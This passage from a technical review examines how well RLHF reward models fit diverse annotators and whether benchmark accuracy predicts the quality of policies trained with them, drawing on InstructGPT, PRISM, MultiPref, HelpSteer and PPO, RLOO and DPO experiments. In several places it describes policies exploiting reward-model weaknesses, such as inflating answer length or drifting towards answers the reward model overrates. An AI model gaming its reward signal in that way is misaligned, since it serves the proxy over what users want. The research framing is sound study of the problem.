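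Ouyang and colleagues tested whether reward models could predict the choices of new labellers while building InstructGPT. They divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on the comparisons of four groups, leaving out each group in turn. The models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out labellers 69.6% of the time.

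The 2.8-point drop is about a third of the 8.4 points that Le and colleagues' models lost on average when they were trained on one helpfulness dataset and tested on another. Those datasets differed in prompts, answers and guidelines as well as annotators, while OpenAI's test mainly changed the annotators. OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the reward models predicted the choices of labellers they were trained on about as well as another labeller's choices would have, though higher accuracy may be possible.

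However, OpenAI had selected the whole team, including the left-out labellers, partly for agreement with its researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75% on comparisons. Everyone followed the same instructions and could ask about hard cases in a shared chat room. The team had about 40 members. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35, and the largest nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%). Leaving out a fifth of this team shows that the reward model had not just learned individual quirks, but it is much weaker evidence about how well the model fits people who have never read OpenAI's instructions.

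OpenAI also hired a separate group of labellers from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training labellers did. But the choice was often easy, since the training labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model 85% of the time. The comparison also tested InstructGPT itself rather than the reward model.

The unscreened labellers agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more often than the screened ones did, so screening was apparently not necessary for consistent labels. Shared instructions may have been enough, or the unscreened group may have compared answers that were easier to tell apart.

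### A test without shared guidelines

A harder test uses people who were never given a shared definition of a good answer. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from many countries, including samples that matched the census in Britain and the United States. Participants talked to language models, often about controversial subjects, and rated the answers by their own standards.

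In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) trained a reward model on the preferences of 1,113 PRISM participants and found that it predicted 64.0% of the choices of 278 others. This is lower than OpenAI's 69.6%, but the prompts, answers and starting models also differed. To measure how much changing the people affected accuracy, we would need to test the model on new comparisons by the original 1,113. Using a starting model with one fourteenth as many parameters lowered accuracy by only about three points, so a larger reward model would probably not close much of the gap.

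PRISM participants also scored answers from 0 to 100, and some used high scores much more freely than others. Raj estimated an offset and a slope for each person to convert the reward model's score into that person's scale. Someone who has rated only a few answers gives an unreliable estimate, so Raj pulled each one towards the average:

personal setting = ω · (own estimate) + (1 − ω) · (average), with ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

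Here τ² is how much people really vary, and V is the uncertainty in one person's estimate. The person's own estimate gets 80% of the weight if V is a quarter of τ², and 25% if V is three times τ².

This correction reduced the typical error in predicting scores from 25.5 points to 23.3. Most of the gain came from learning that some people give higher scores to everything, and that part remained even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores. The correction left pairwise accuracy unchanged, because stretching or shifting one person's scale doesn't change which of two answers has the higher score, as long as the slope is positive.

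Raj checked whether age, gender, region, education, politics or English fluency explained the differences in scale. Only gender had a statistically reliable effect, and it accounted for 1.8% of the variation in the offset. So a company couldn't use demographic categories instead of individual data here, though demographics might still help predict which answers people prefer.

### Why annotators disagree

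PRISM has only one annotator per prompt, so it can't show how often two people disagree about the same pair. *Diverging Preferences* examines two datasets that can. MultiPref, from the Allen Institute for AI, has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, counting the labels that NVIDIA filtered out.

The researchers called a pair disputed if annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were disputed. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, far below the 0.89 that NVIDIA reported for HelpSteer3-Preference after filtering. The HelpSteer2 figures come from separate ratings of each answer, so two equal ratings count as a tie, which may hide some disputes.

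Annotators disagree for at least three reasons. One may make an error, such as missing a false claim, which more careful checking would help with. The task may also be unclear, so that each answer suits a different reading of it. For example, one HelpSteer2 prompt told the model to pretend to be a database server. One answer described itself as a server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Better instructions or a clarifying question could settle such a case. Finally, annotators may understand both answers but want different things, and more careful labelling won't change what they want.

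The researchers read samples of disputed pairs and recorded the apparent causes. A pair could have more than one.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Length or amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Whether to refuse | 5% | 4% |
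| How to refuse | 20% | 0% |

The researchers conclude that individual taste causes most disagreement. That may be too strong, because they inferred the causes from the text instead of asking the annotators. Most pairs of answers differ in length, so a difference in length doesn't show that length decided anyone's choice, and the researchers couldn't detect careless clicks from the text. Three of the researchers also agreed only moderately about the causes, with a kappa of about 0.6. Still, many of the disputes look like ones that reasonable people would have. Few of them concern deep values, apart from the arguments over refusals in MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

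### What reward models do with disputed pairs

The accuracy ceiling is low on disputed pairs, so a more useful question is whether a reward model recognises that a pair is disputed.

The researchers trained a standard reward model on the majority labels in MultiPref, starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct. The model gave its preferred answer an average probability of 79% when no annotator opposed the majority, 80% on disputed pairs, and 82% when annotators strongly preferred opposite answers. Training on every individual label lowered these figures to 67%, 66% and 69%, so the model was less confident overall, but its confidence still did not distinguish disputed pairs from undisputed ones. A policy trained with either reward model would learn to take one side on disputed pairs.

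The same experiments provide some evidence about transfer. The reward model trained on MultiPref's majority labels matched 66.3% of the individual choices made by MultiPref's annotators. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model from 2024, trained on other public datasets, matched 65.1%, and NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model matched 63.8%. The test had 500 pairs, so each figure has a standard error of up to about two points. The two outside models are larger, which probably helped them, but training on the test's own annotators still gave a much smaller advantage here than the 9.4 points in Meta's comparison.

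Labels from a language model tend to hide disagreement between people, because the model often picks a clear winner where people are divided. A language model given a widely used judging prompt picked a winner in 73.8% of MultiPref's disputed pairs, almost the same as the 73.1% for pairs on which people agreed. When people were divided between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the model chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%.

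### When the answers are too alike

A reward model may seem to fit new annotators only because there was little to disagree about in the answers they compared. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the preferences of 15,000 people with the answers of 21 language models. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. Two answers leaned towards opposite values, one was balanced, and one was an ordinary answer from Llama.

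Most of the prompts tested two well-known dimensions from international surveys of values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. People varied widely within every country, but the models' English answers were nearly all secular and favoured self-expression. Only 41% of the participants' scores fell within the models' range. When the researchers sampled four answers from one model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values an average of 15% of the time across models.

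Pukdee and colleagues' theory implies that labels for such similar answers contain little information about how people value religion or security, however varied the annotators are. OpenAI's labellers compared answers from its own models, so the drop in accuracy may be small partly because few of the choices were divisive.

Zhang and colleagues got more varied answers by asking one model for four answers "that represent diverse values" in a single request. Of the resulting sets, 60% included an answer with traditional values. To test whether this helped training, they took prompts from PRISM and had a judge based on GPT-4o choose the answers closest to a given value. Policies fine-tuned on ordinary answers barely moved towards the value, while those fine-tuned on the more varied answers beat the original model in about 70–90% of comparisons. The same AI judge chose the training answers and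 scored the results, and the experiment trained policies directly instead of a conventional reward model. It therefore shows that varied answers make preferences easier to learn, but not that the data would predict real annotators' choices.

Meta then used the method to collect a public dataset called Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Meta paid them $28 to $90 an hour through a data-labelling platform. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. Zhang and colleagues count 115 annotators for HH-RLHF, all working in English. A public dataset can therefore represent a much wider range of people than one made by a team that a company hires for its own use.

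### Vendors and strong opinions

The vendor may also affect the labels. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI gave strong verdicts while Translated gave hedged ones. Wang and colleagues offered two explanations for this difference, the vendors' training and Translated's older, easier prompts. Comparing all the parts of the data with NVIDIA's previous dataset shows that neither is enough by itself.

| Data | Vendor | Source of prompts | Most common verdicts |
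|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | Mostly ShareGPT (older) | Close to a tie |
| HelpSteer3, code | Scale AI | ShareGPT (older) | One answer clearly better |
| HelpSteer3, general and science | Scale AI | WildChat (newer) | One answer clearly better |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT (older) | Close to a tie |

Scale AI's annotators also hedged in HelpSteer2-Preference, so the vendor alone doesn't predict strong verdicts. The age of the prompts doesn't either, because the code prompts were as old as the multilingual ones and still received strong verdicts. Code may make differences more obvious, or Scale AI may have changed its training between the two projects. Giving both vendors the same few hundred pairs would settle the question at little cost.

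The standard Bradley-Terry loss depends only on which response an annotator preferred, not on how strongly. A loss with margins, like Meta's, would push the scores of two responses further apart when the label comes from a vendor whose annotators habitually choose "much better". A reward model trained on a mix of two vendors' labels could then learn a difference in habits as if it were a difference in quality. NVIDIA's filtering compares annotators only with others judging the same pair, so it doesn't remove this problem.

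### Keeping disagreement in the training data

Developers can train on the share of annotators who preferred each answer instead of taking a majority vote. The Bradley-Terry loss can use these shares, but *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that the loss can represent disagreement only by bringing the two answers' scores closer together. If half of annotators prefer a blunt answer and half a gentle one, the best gap between their scores is zero, the same as for two nearly identical answers that annotators had no preference between.

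A variance-aware reward model gives each answer two numbers, a mean score r and a spread s that represents how much opinions of it vary. The predicted preference is

P(A over B) = Φ[(r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's mean is one point higher and both spreads are 0.5, the formula predicts that 92% of people will prefer A. With spreads of 2, it predicts 64%, even though the means haven't changed.

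Preference pairs alone can't determine these means and spreads, because doubling all of them leaves every prediction the same. Fang and colleagues solve this with two extra labels per answer, showing whether its quality passes a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 50% of people would place an answer above 1, its mean is 1. If 84% would place it above 0, its spread is about 1. If only 69% would, its spread is about 2, so the answer is more divisive.

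Fang and colleagues report consistent improvements over other methods on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. But existing datasets lack the threshold labels, so they made them from the scores of another reward model or a language-model judge. The estimated spread therefore depends partly on automated judgments of quality. Fang and colleagues also cite earlier work by Frick in which a similar model without threshold labels did about as well as a Bradley-Terry model.

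Such methods can help even when they don't improve accuracy. The variance model in *Diverging Preferences* matched 66.4% of individual labels in MultiPref, against 66.3% for the ordinary reward model. But given one disputed pair and one undisputed pair, it would rank the disputed one as more divisive about 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the ordinary model and 50% for guessing. This is useful for finding pairs that need more labels, though it would still miss many of them.

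*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) treats agreement between annotators as a sign of how strong a preference is. Its method groups similar comparisons and ranks those in each group from strongest to weakest preference, by either annotator agreement or response time. It compares response times only within a group, such as one annotator's work, because a slow reader may take longer over an easy choice than a fast reader takes over a hard one.

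The reward model then learns to give the stronger preferences larger score gaps. For two comparisons with gaps g₁ and g₂, where the first preference should be stronger, the loss is

loss = −ln [e^g₁ / (e^g₁ + e^g₂ + 1)] − ln [e^g₂ / (e^g₂ + 1)]

If g₁ is 1.7 and g₂ is 0.5, the loss is 0.87. If g₁ is 0.5 and g₂ is 1.7, the loss is 1.76, although the model still scores the preferred answer higher in both comparisons. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss would be the same in either case. When a group has only one comparison, the loss reduces to the ordinary one, so developers can mix in data that lack any measure of strength.

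In tests on artificial data with simulated response times, ResponseRank matched a Bradley-Terry model's accuracy or its estimates of preference strength with 61–83% of the data. Shuffling the response times removed the benefit, which confirms that it came from the information in them. Kaufmann and colleagues also report better results on language data when they used annotator agreement to measure strength. But the method still produces a single score and treats an even split among annotators as a weak preference, so it can't distinguish indifference from two groups with strong, opposing views.

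### Following a preference stated in the prompt

If users say what they want in the prompt, a reward model can adjust its ranking to suit each of them rather than apply a single ranking to everyone. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether current reward models can do this. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differ in formality, length, technical level, objectivity and organisation. A language model then wrote a prompt to suit each answer. For armed robbery, for example, a request for a precise legal definition fits a short, formal answer, while a request to explain it to teenagers at a community workshop fits a long, casual one.

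Zhou and Li tested 24 reward model configurations. The best at picking the right answer out of four was Qwen3-235B, a general language model told to rank the answers. It was right only 49.27% of the time, where guessing would get 25%. Skywork-Reward-V2, with 8 billion parameters, was almost as accurate at 49.16% and had the best pairwise accuracy, 69.97%.

Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning often changed how a model ranked the answers. Skywork's model put the four answers in the same order for all three versions of a prompt 58% of the time, and Qwen3-235B did so 16% of the time. This is a strict test, because four answers can be ordered in 24 ways, but a user would not expect a paraphrase to matter.

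Better general training data seems to help only a little. Skywork's second-generation model based on Llama 3.1 8B beat its 2024 predecessor by about 16 points on the average of seven standard benchmarks, but by only 3.3 points on RMGAP's pairs. A reward model that learns which answers are usually better doesn't necessarily learn to recognize when someone has asked for an answer that would normally be worse.

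RMGAP measures whether a reward model favours answers that match a stylistic preference revealed in the prompt, which is narrower than fit to different annotators. Language models wrote both the prompts and the answers, and no real users chose among them. A user who wants a religious answer to a question about grief may not think to say so. A reward model could therefore score perfectly on RMGAP and still favour the values of the people who labelled its training data.

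### One guideline or many opinions

*The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 papers and found no clear answer on how best to collect feedback about subjective preferences and values. The practical choice is often between giving annotators a common guideline and asking them for their own opinions, as PRISM did.

A common guideline has advantages. A chatbot must eventually give one answer, and its developer is responsible for that answer. Annotators' personal views on when to refuse a dangerous request are a poor substitute for the developer's decision. A guideline also reduces errors, clarifies tasks, and lets new annotators continue the work of those who leave. Ouyang and colleagues kept their annotation team small so they could communicate closely with it.

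When annotators work from a guideline, their agreement may show only that they followed it. Users haven't read the guideline and may not share its priorities. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they fitted InstructGPT partly to their own preferences, because they wrote the instructions and settled the hard cases. They add that the average labeller may be the wrong standard for text that affects a minority group, whose members' preferences might deserve more weight. Most of their comparisons had only one label, which made it hard to see where preferences conflicted.

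The case for a guideline is strongest where there is a correct answer or a safety rule to apply. For tone, length and contested values, individual labels are worth keeping even if the developer later trains on the majority, because they cannot be recovered from the majority vote.

Labeling each pair several times is expensive. A budget of 10,000 labels can cover 10,000 pairs once or 1,000 pairs ten times, but the second option covers far fewer kinds of request. A sensible compromise is to label most pairs once and have a broad sample of users judge a small part of the same data without the guideline. The developer could then measure how well its reward model predicts those users' judgments and see which disagreements its own annotators had missed.

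## Results when reward models are used to train language models

A reward model that fits a wide range of annotators may still not produce a better policy, and testing whether it does takes a long time. Malik and colleagues could evaluate a typical 8-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench 2 in eight minutes, but training one policy with it took two days on 16 GPUs. Developers therefore usually choose a reward model by its accuracy and assume that the policy will benefit.

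### How best-of-N and reinforcement learning differ

Best-of-N leaves the language model unchanged and makes no answer more than N times as likely. If the model would write an answer once in a million attempts, best-of-16 will return it at most 16 times in a million. The reward model therefore scores mostly ordinary answers. Only its ranking matters, because the top-scoring answer is returned whether it leads by 0.01 or by 3.

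With enough updates, reinforcement learning can turn a kind of answer that was too rare to appear in any preference pair into the usual one. The penalty for moving away from the starting model only slows this drift. If the reward model overrates some unusual kind of answer, the language model is likely to learn to produce it.

Best-of-N has a milder version of the same risk, since a larger N makes it more likely that the reward model overrates one of the answers. Frick and colleagues point out that, by a standard statistical measure, choosing among 32 answers shifts a model's output about as far as PPO typically does.

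### Best-of-N with 113 reward models

Malik and colleagues tested best-of-N with 113 reward models. A version of Tulu 3 8B with supervised training only wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests covering mathematics, coding, knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and chat. For each reward model, the researchers then calculated the score Tulu would have got if it had always given the answer that the reward model ranked first.

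These results correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2. The Factuality domain was the best single predictor, and the Math domain predicted results on coding as well as mathematics. Focus and Ties were weaker predictors, probably because none of the seven tests measures those skills.

The correlation would probably be lower among good reward models used with a strong language model. The 113 reward models ranged widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Malik and colleagues also deliberately chose a fairly weak language model. When they tried stronger ones, more of the 16 answers were correct, so the reward model's choice mattered less.

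Newer reward models seem to work better with a large N than the older ones that did poorly on coding problems. Liu and colleagues ran their Skywork-Reward-V2 models on five tests with known answers, and the results kept improving as N increased, except for one small model on one science test.

### Seventeen policies trained with PPO

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO, then averaged each policy's results over nine tests. The starting model scored 54.1. The table groups the runs by how the researchers made the reward model. The last two columns come from different sets of tests, so their scores can't be compared.

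| Reward model started from | Preference data | Runs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu and Skywork | 3 | 64.8–68.7% | 51.7–53.8 | 59.8–60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu | 6 | 49.8–60.0% | 48.0–53.6 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork | 2 | 65.6–66.7% | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 2 | 71.9–72.9% | 55.7–56.4 | 54.5–55.8 |
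| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 1 | 69.4% | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu, labels deliberately swapped | 3 | 6.1–42.0% | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The nine reward models in the first two rows differ by up to 19 points on RewardBench 2, but the policies trained with them all scored within 1.2 points of one another. The best policy was trained with a reward model that scored only 55.6% on the benchmark. Among these nine, the correlation between benchmark score and policy score is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few runs.

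The very bad reward models did score low on the benchmark. Training with the one that scored 21.9%, slightly worse than guessing, did not change the policy's performance, and training with the one that scored 6.1% made it much worse.

The policies may have levelled off for reasons unrelated to the reward models. A version of Tulu 3 8B trained on the same Tulu preference pairs without a separate reward model scored 60.3, which may be about the highest score this model can reach on these tests with those pairs. Malik and colleagues also reported only the best version saved during each run, so their scores don't show whether a reward model helped at first and did damage later.

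### Lineage and prompts

The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores but produced some of the worst policies. Three of the runs are fairly comparable because their reward models were trained for one pass on the same combined data with the same learning rate, and differed mainly in the starting model. The reward model built on Tulu scored 67.9% on RewardBench 2 and raised the policy's score by 6.3 points. The two built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.9% and 71.9% but raised the policy's score by only 0.4 and 1.7 points. Weakening the penalty on the policy for moving away from its own starting model didn't eliminate the difference.

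Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model and the policy should come from the same line of training. The mismatch here was small by that standard, since Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model.

The same Llama-based reward models performed best in best-of-16, where they chose among answers from the same Tulu model, so they could evidently judge the policy's answers before training began. The problem must have arisen during training, either because the policy moved towards answers that the reward models overrated or because their scores gave it too little guidance, but the runs don't show which.

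Reward models trained only on Skywork's data also did one to three points worse, even when they started from Tulu. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the prompts, since PPO used prompts from the Tulu data, which these reward models were not trained on. But the Tulu data also includes answers written by the Tulu model itself, which makes it partly on-policy, unlike Skywork's. Either difference could explain the loss. These two reward models were also mediocre at best-of-16, so some of their weakness had nothing to do with PPO.

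### NVIDIA's long answers

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with three reward models: the English and multilingual ones trained on HelpSteer3-Preference, and an older one trained on HelpSteer2-Preference. They used RLOO, a simpler algorithm than PPO. The policy writes four answers to a prompt, and RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average of the other three. It then makes the answer more likely if its reward is above that average and less likely if it is below.

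Arena Hard consists of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, and a language model judges the responses. The table compares the reward models' accuracy with the policies' results.

| Reward model used | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Arena Hard | WildBench | Characters per Arena Hard answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 62.4 | 52.5 | 3,020 |
| Multilingual | 82.4% | 69.4% | 69.8 | 55.5 | 2,946 |
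| Older NVIDIA model | 70.7% | 66.9% | 80.7 | 58.9 | 3,558 |
| English | 79.9% | 73.7% | 87.0 | 60.0 | 10,203 |

The multilingual reward model scored highest on RM-Bench, but the language model trained with it improved the least. The older reward model was the least accurate on both benchmarks, yet the language model trained with it scored 11 points higher on Arena Hard than the one trained with the multilingual reward model. The language model trained with the English reward model performed best, and its answers were more than three times as long as the starting model's.

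Reinforcement learning amplified the modest preference for length in the English data, producing answers far longer than most of those the reward model had trained on. When a prompt asked for a folk melody in ABC notation, a way of writing tunes as text, the starting model gave a tune and a short explanation. The policy trained with the English reward model added a guide to the notation, a justification for the musical choices, a list of software and tips for composing. Wang and colleagues suggest that beginners would find this useful, which may be true, but many people would want only the tune.

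The same effect appeared on a smaller scale with headings. The preference for headings in the multilingual data barely affected the reward model's accuracy, but the policy trained with that reward model used about twice as many headings on Arena Hard as before. Its use of bold text and lists fell. Small stylistic preferences in the data can therefore become obvious only after training a policy.

Since the judge is a language model, some of the English policy's lead may come from the judge favouring long, elaborate answers. RM-Bench was designed to penalise that preference, which would explain why it predicted these results so badly. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the older reward model raised the Arena Hard score by 18 points with answers only 18% longer, and the multilingual one raised it by 7 points with slightly shorter answers.

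The policies were also trained on different prompts, which makes the comparison less fair. Each policy's prompts came from its own reward model's data, so the multilingual policy was trained on prompts in 13 languages other than English, but the tests are mostly in English. It also had only about a quarter as many prompts as the English policy. A fairer test would train all three policies on the same prompts and have people judge the answers.

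The English reward model was also harder to train with. The policy collapsed after about 140 steps at the learning rate that had worked in NVIDIA's earlier research, so the team had to restart training at a lower rate.

### Policies judged by 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues asked people to judge language models trained with nine popular reward models. They used each reward model to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The Llama model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The answer the reward model scored highest became the chosen answer, and a lower-ranked answer became the rejected one, with the same rank used for every reward model. The researchers then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the chosen answers without further scoring.

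Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the resulting policies over six days in September 2024 and cast 12,190 votes. The table shows the scores, each with a 95% margin of error of about 10 points. "Private" means that the makers have not released the reward model's preference data.

| Reward model used | Preference data | Policy's Arena score |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | Private | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | Private | 1209 |
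| InternLM2-7B-Reward | Private | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-RM-8B | Public | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Public | 1189 |
| None | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Public | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Public | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | Private | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Public | 1172 |

The largest lead over the untrained model was 38 points, which means winning about 55% of votes. That gain is still worthwhile, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 led the untrained model by only 50 points. Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement, including both of Skywork's, which were near the top of RewardBench at the time.

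The three best policies were trained with reward models that used private data, but this is weak evidence for private data in general. InternLM2's 20-billion-parameter reward model also used private data and did no better than Skywork's. Four of the study's authors helped make Athene, and the public model OffsetBias finished 4 points behind InternLM2's smaller model, well within the margin of error.

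Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on individual human votes was the best predictor of the score of the policy trained with it, with a correlation of up to 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they judged each reward model by its weakest categories of prompt instead of its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area during training. A reward model's ability to rank whole chatbots predicted almost nothing about its policy's score. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model was the best at ranking chatbots, but its policy was among the worst.

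The correlation of 0.77 comes from only nine policies, so the true value could easily be between about 0.2 and 0.95, and the measure that produced it was the best of many the researchers compared. The votes used to measure accuracy also came from the same website as the votes used to judge the policies. DPO used only the reward models' rankings, so this experiment couldn't detect any effect from the size of the gaps between scores.

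### Skywork's improved data and its policies

Liu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that better preference data can improve a policy. They used four Skywork reward models to train policies from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B by reinforcement learning. The table gives each policy's average over four chat tests, next to the reward model's average over the seven benchmarks that Skywork uses.

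| Reward model used | Reward benchmarks | Llama policy | Qwen policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, supervised training only | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| 2024 model, 8B | 69.1% | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| 2024 model, 27B | 71.2% | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| V2, built on Qwen3 4B | 77.8% | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| V2, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 85.8% | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The policies rank in the same order as the reward models used to train them in both columns. Replacing the old 8-billion-parameter reward model with the new one, which differs mainly in its preference data, raised the Llama policy's score by 9.3 points and the Qwen policy's by 6.4. Training with the old reward model had left the Llama policy worse than supervised training alone.

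These results seem to conflict with the PPO runs, in which reward models of very different accuracy produced equally good policies. The tests may explain part of the difference, because language models judge these chat tests and may give higher scores to long, polished answers, which wouldn't help on a mathematics test. Skywork's new reward model also scored 84.1% on RewardBench 2, while the best reward model in the PPO runs scored 72.9%.

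The Qwen results also show that a reward model can improve a policy of a different lineage. The reward model built on Llama raised the Qwen policy by 12.3 points, more than the one built on Qwen3 did. This isn't a clean test of lineage, because the Qwen3 reward model was half the size and less accurate. But a reward model trained on such a large and varied collection has probably been trained on outputs from many models, which may make it less dependent on sharing a lineage with the policy.

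The best Skywork policies slightly outscored the official chat versions of the same language models, which averaged 40.2 for Llama and 51.2 for Qwen. However, the official Llama model still led on one of the four tests, and Meta had to train it for many other purposes. Skywork's reward model also started from that official model, so Meta's private data contributed to the result. The comparison therefore doesn't show that curated public data had caught up with Meta's in-house annotation.

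### The spread of scores

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still teach a policy very slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves this by looking at how reinforcement learning uses the scores. In the simplest case, where the policy has a separate setting for each possible answer, one update changes the setting for answer y by an amount proportional to

π(y) · (r(y) − r̄)

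Here π(y) is the probability that the policy writes answer y, r(y) is that answer's reward, and r̄ is the average reward of the policy's answers. If the policy's usual answers all have nearly the same reward, r(y) − r̄ is close to zero and the policy changes little.

Suppose a policy writes a mediocre answer 90% of the time, a good one 5% of the time and a bad one 5% of the time. The table shows how strongly three invented reward models would push it towards the good answer.

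| Reward model | Good | Mediocre | Bad | Push towards the good answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ranking, wide gaps | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.0115 |
| Correct ranking, narrow gaps | 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.0005 |
| Mediocre ranked below bad | 1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.0520 |

The first two reward models have perfect accuracy, but the second gives a training signal only a twenty-third as strong as the first. The third makes a mistake, but its signal is more than four times as strong as the first's because it scores the policy's usual answer so low. Its mistake also makes the bad answer slightly more likely.

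The theorem shows that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow, while a much less accurate one could work faster. It doesn't show how often real reward models behave like this. Multiplying the second model's scores in the table by 100 would solve the problem, but this works less well when a reward model separates answers widely on some prompts and barely on others, because it would make the wide gaps enormous.

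The spread of a reward model's scores also depends on the policy. A reward model may clearly separate one language model's answers but give another's nearly identical scores. This could be why Llama-based reward models worked so well for best-of-N selection among Tulu's answers, which needs only the ranking, but so badly for training Tulu. The PPO runs don't test this explanation.

### New measures from 2026

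Later research supports the view that ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to how well a reward model will train a policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights ranking errors by how much harm they are expected to do during training. In tests with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, this "harm-aware" accuracy usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy, though the correlation was sometimes weak.

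Generative reward models can also choose the right answer for a bad reason. *R-Align* (2026) found that their accuracy consistently had a low correlation with the quality of the policies they trained. A score that also checked the reasoning in their critiques had a correlation of 0.947 when measured on HelpSteer3. A policy may learn whatever the critique wrongly praised, even if the verdict was right.

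*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models account for individual users' preferences, and reports that its scores predict best-of-N and PPO results better than other benchmarks. Each of these three measures did best in the study that introduced it. None of the studies repeats the 17 PPO runs, so the evidence for the size of the lineage effect still comes mainly from one research team and one small policy.

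### Downloading, retraining or collecting new labels

A good public reward model is a sensible first choice for best-of-N. Benchmark scores predict best-of-N results fairly well, and lineage didn't seem to matter. A developer should still test the reward model on its own prompts, and look at scores in the benchmark domains closest to its use instead of the average.

Reinforcement learning requires more caution. Malik and colleagues advise developers to take the data and training method behind a high-scoring reward model and apply them to a model from their own policy's lineage. Training an 8-billion-parameter reward model for one pass took them 64 GPU-hours, a twelfth of what a single PPO run needed. With so little compute required, it is hardly worth risking a long run on a reward model from another lineage.

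Skywork hasn't released the preference pairs used to train its second-generation reward models, so a developer who wants their accuracy has to use the models as they are or rebuild the data. The Qwen results suggest that using them as they are can work. To decide, the developer could run a short trial comparing them with a retrained public alternative, using the same policy and prompts.

New labels are most useful when the policy starts writing answers that the existing pairs don't cover. NVIDIA's English policy, for example, had few training pairs that could show how people rate a 10,000-character answer. Comparisons between that policy's long answers and shorter ones would address this gap directly. Meta's weekly collection was meant to close gaps of this kind.

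A language model can label on-policy data in place of paid annotators. Reward models trained on the Tulu pairs, which GPT-4o labeled, produced some of the best policies in the PPO runs. But a language model that favors long answers can't correct the same bias in a reward model, so a developer needs people for that, or at least a judge without the bias.

Researchers can use disagreement between reward models to help choose which answers people should label. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) train one language model to write answers on which a group of preference models will agree, and a second to write rival answers that make them disagree. In small experiments with an artificial stand-in for human judgement, this method found more comparisons that the group got wrong. It can miss errors that all the models share, such as a preference for longer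 answers, which models trained on the same data may all have learned. Tracking the average length of the policy's answers during training would reveal this problem with almost no extra effort.
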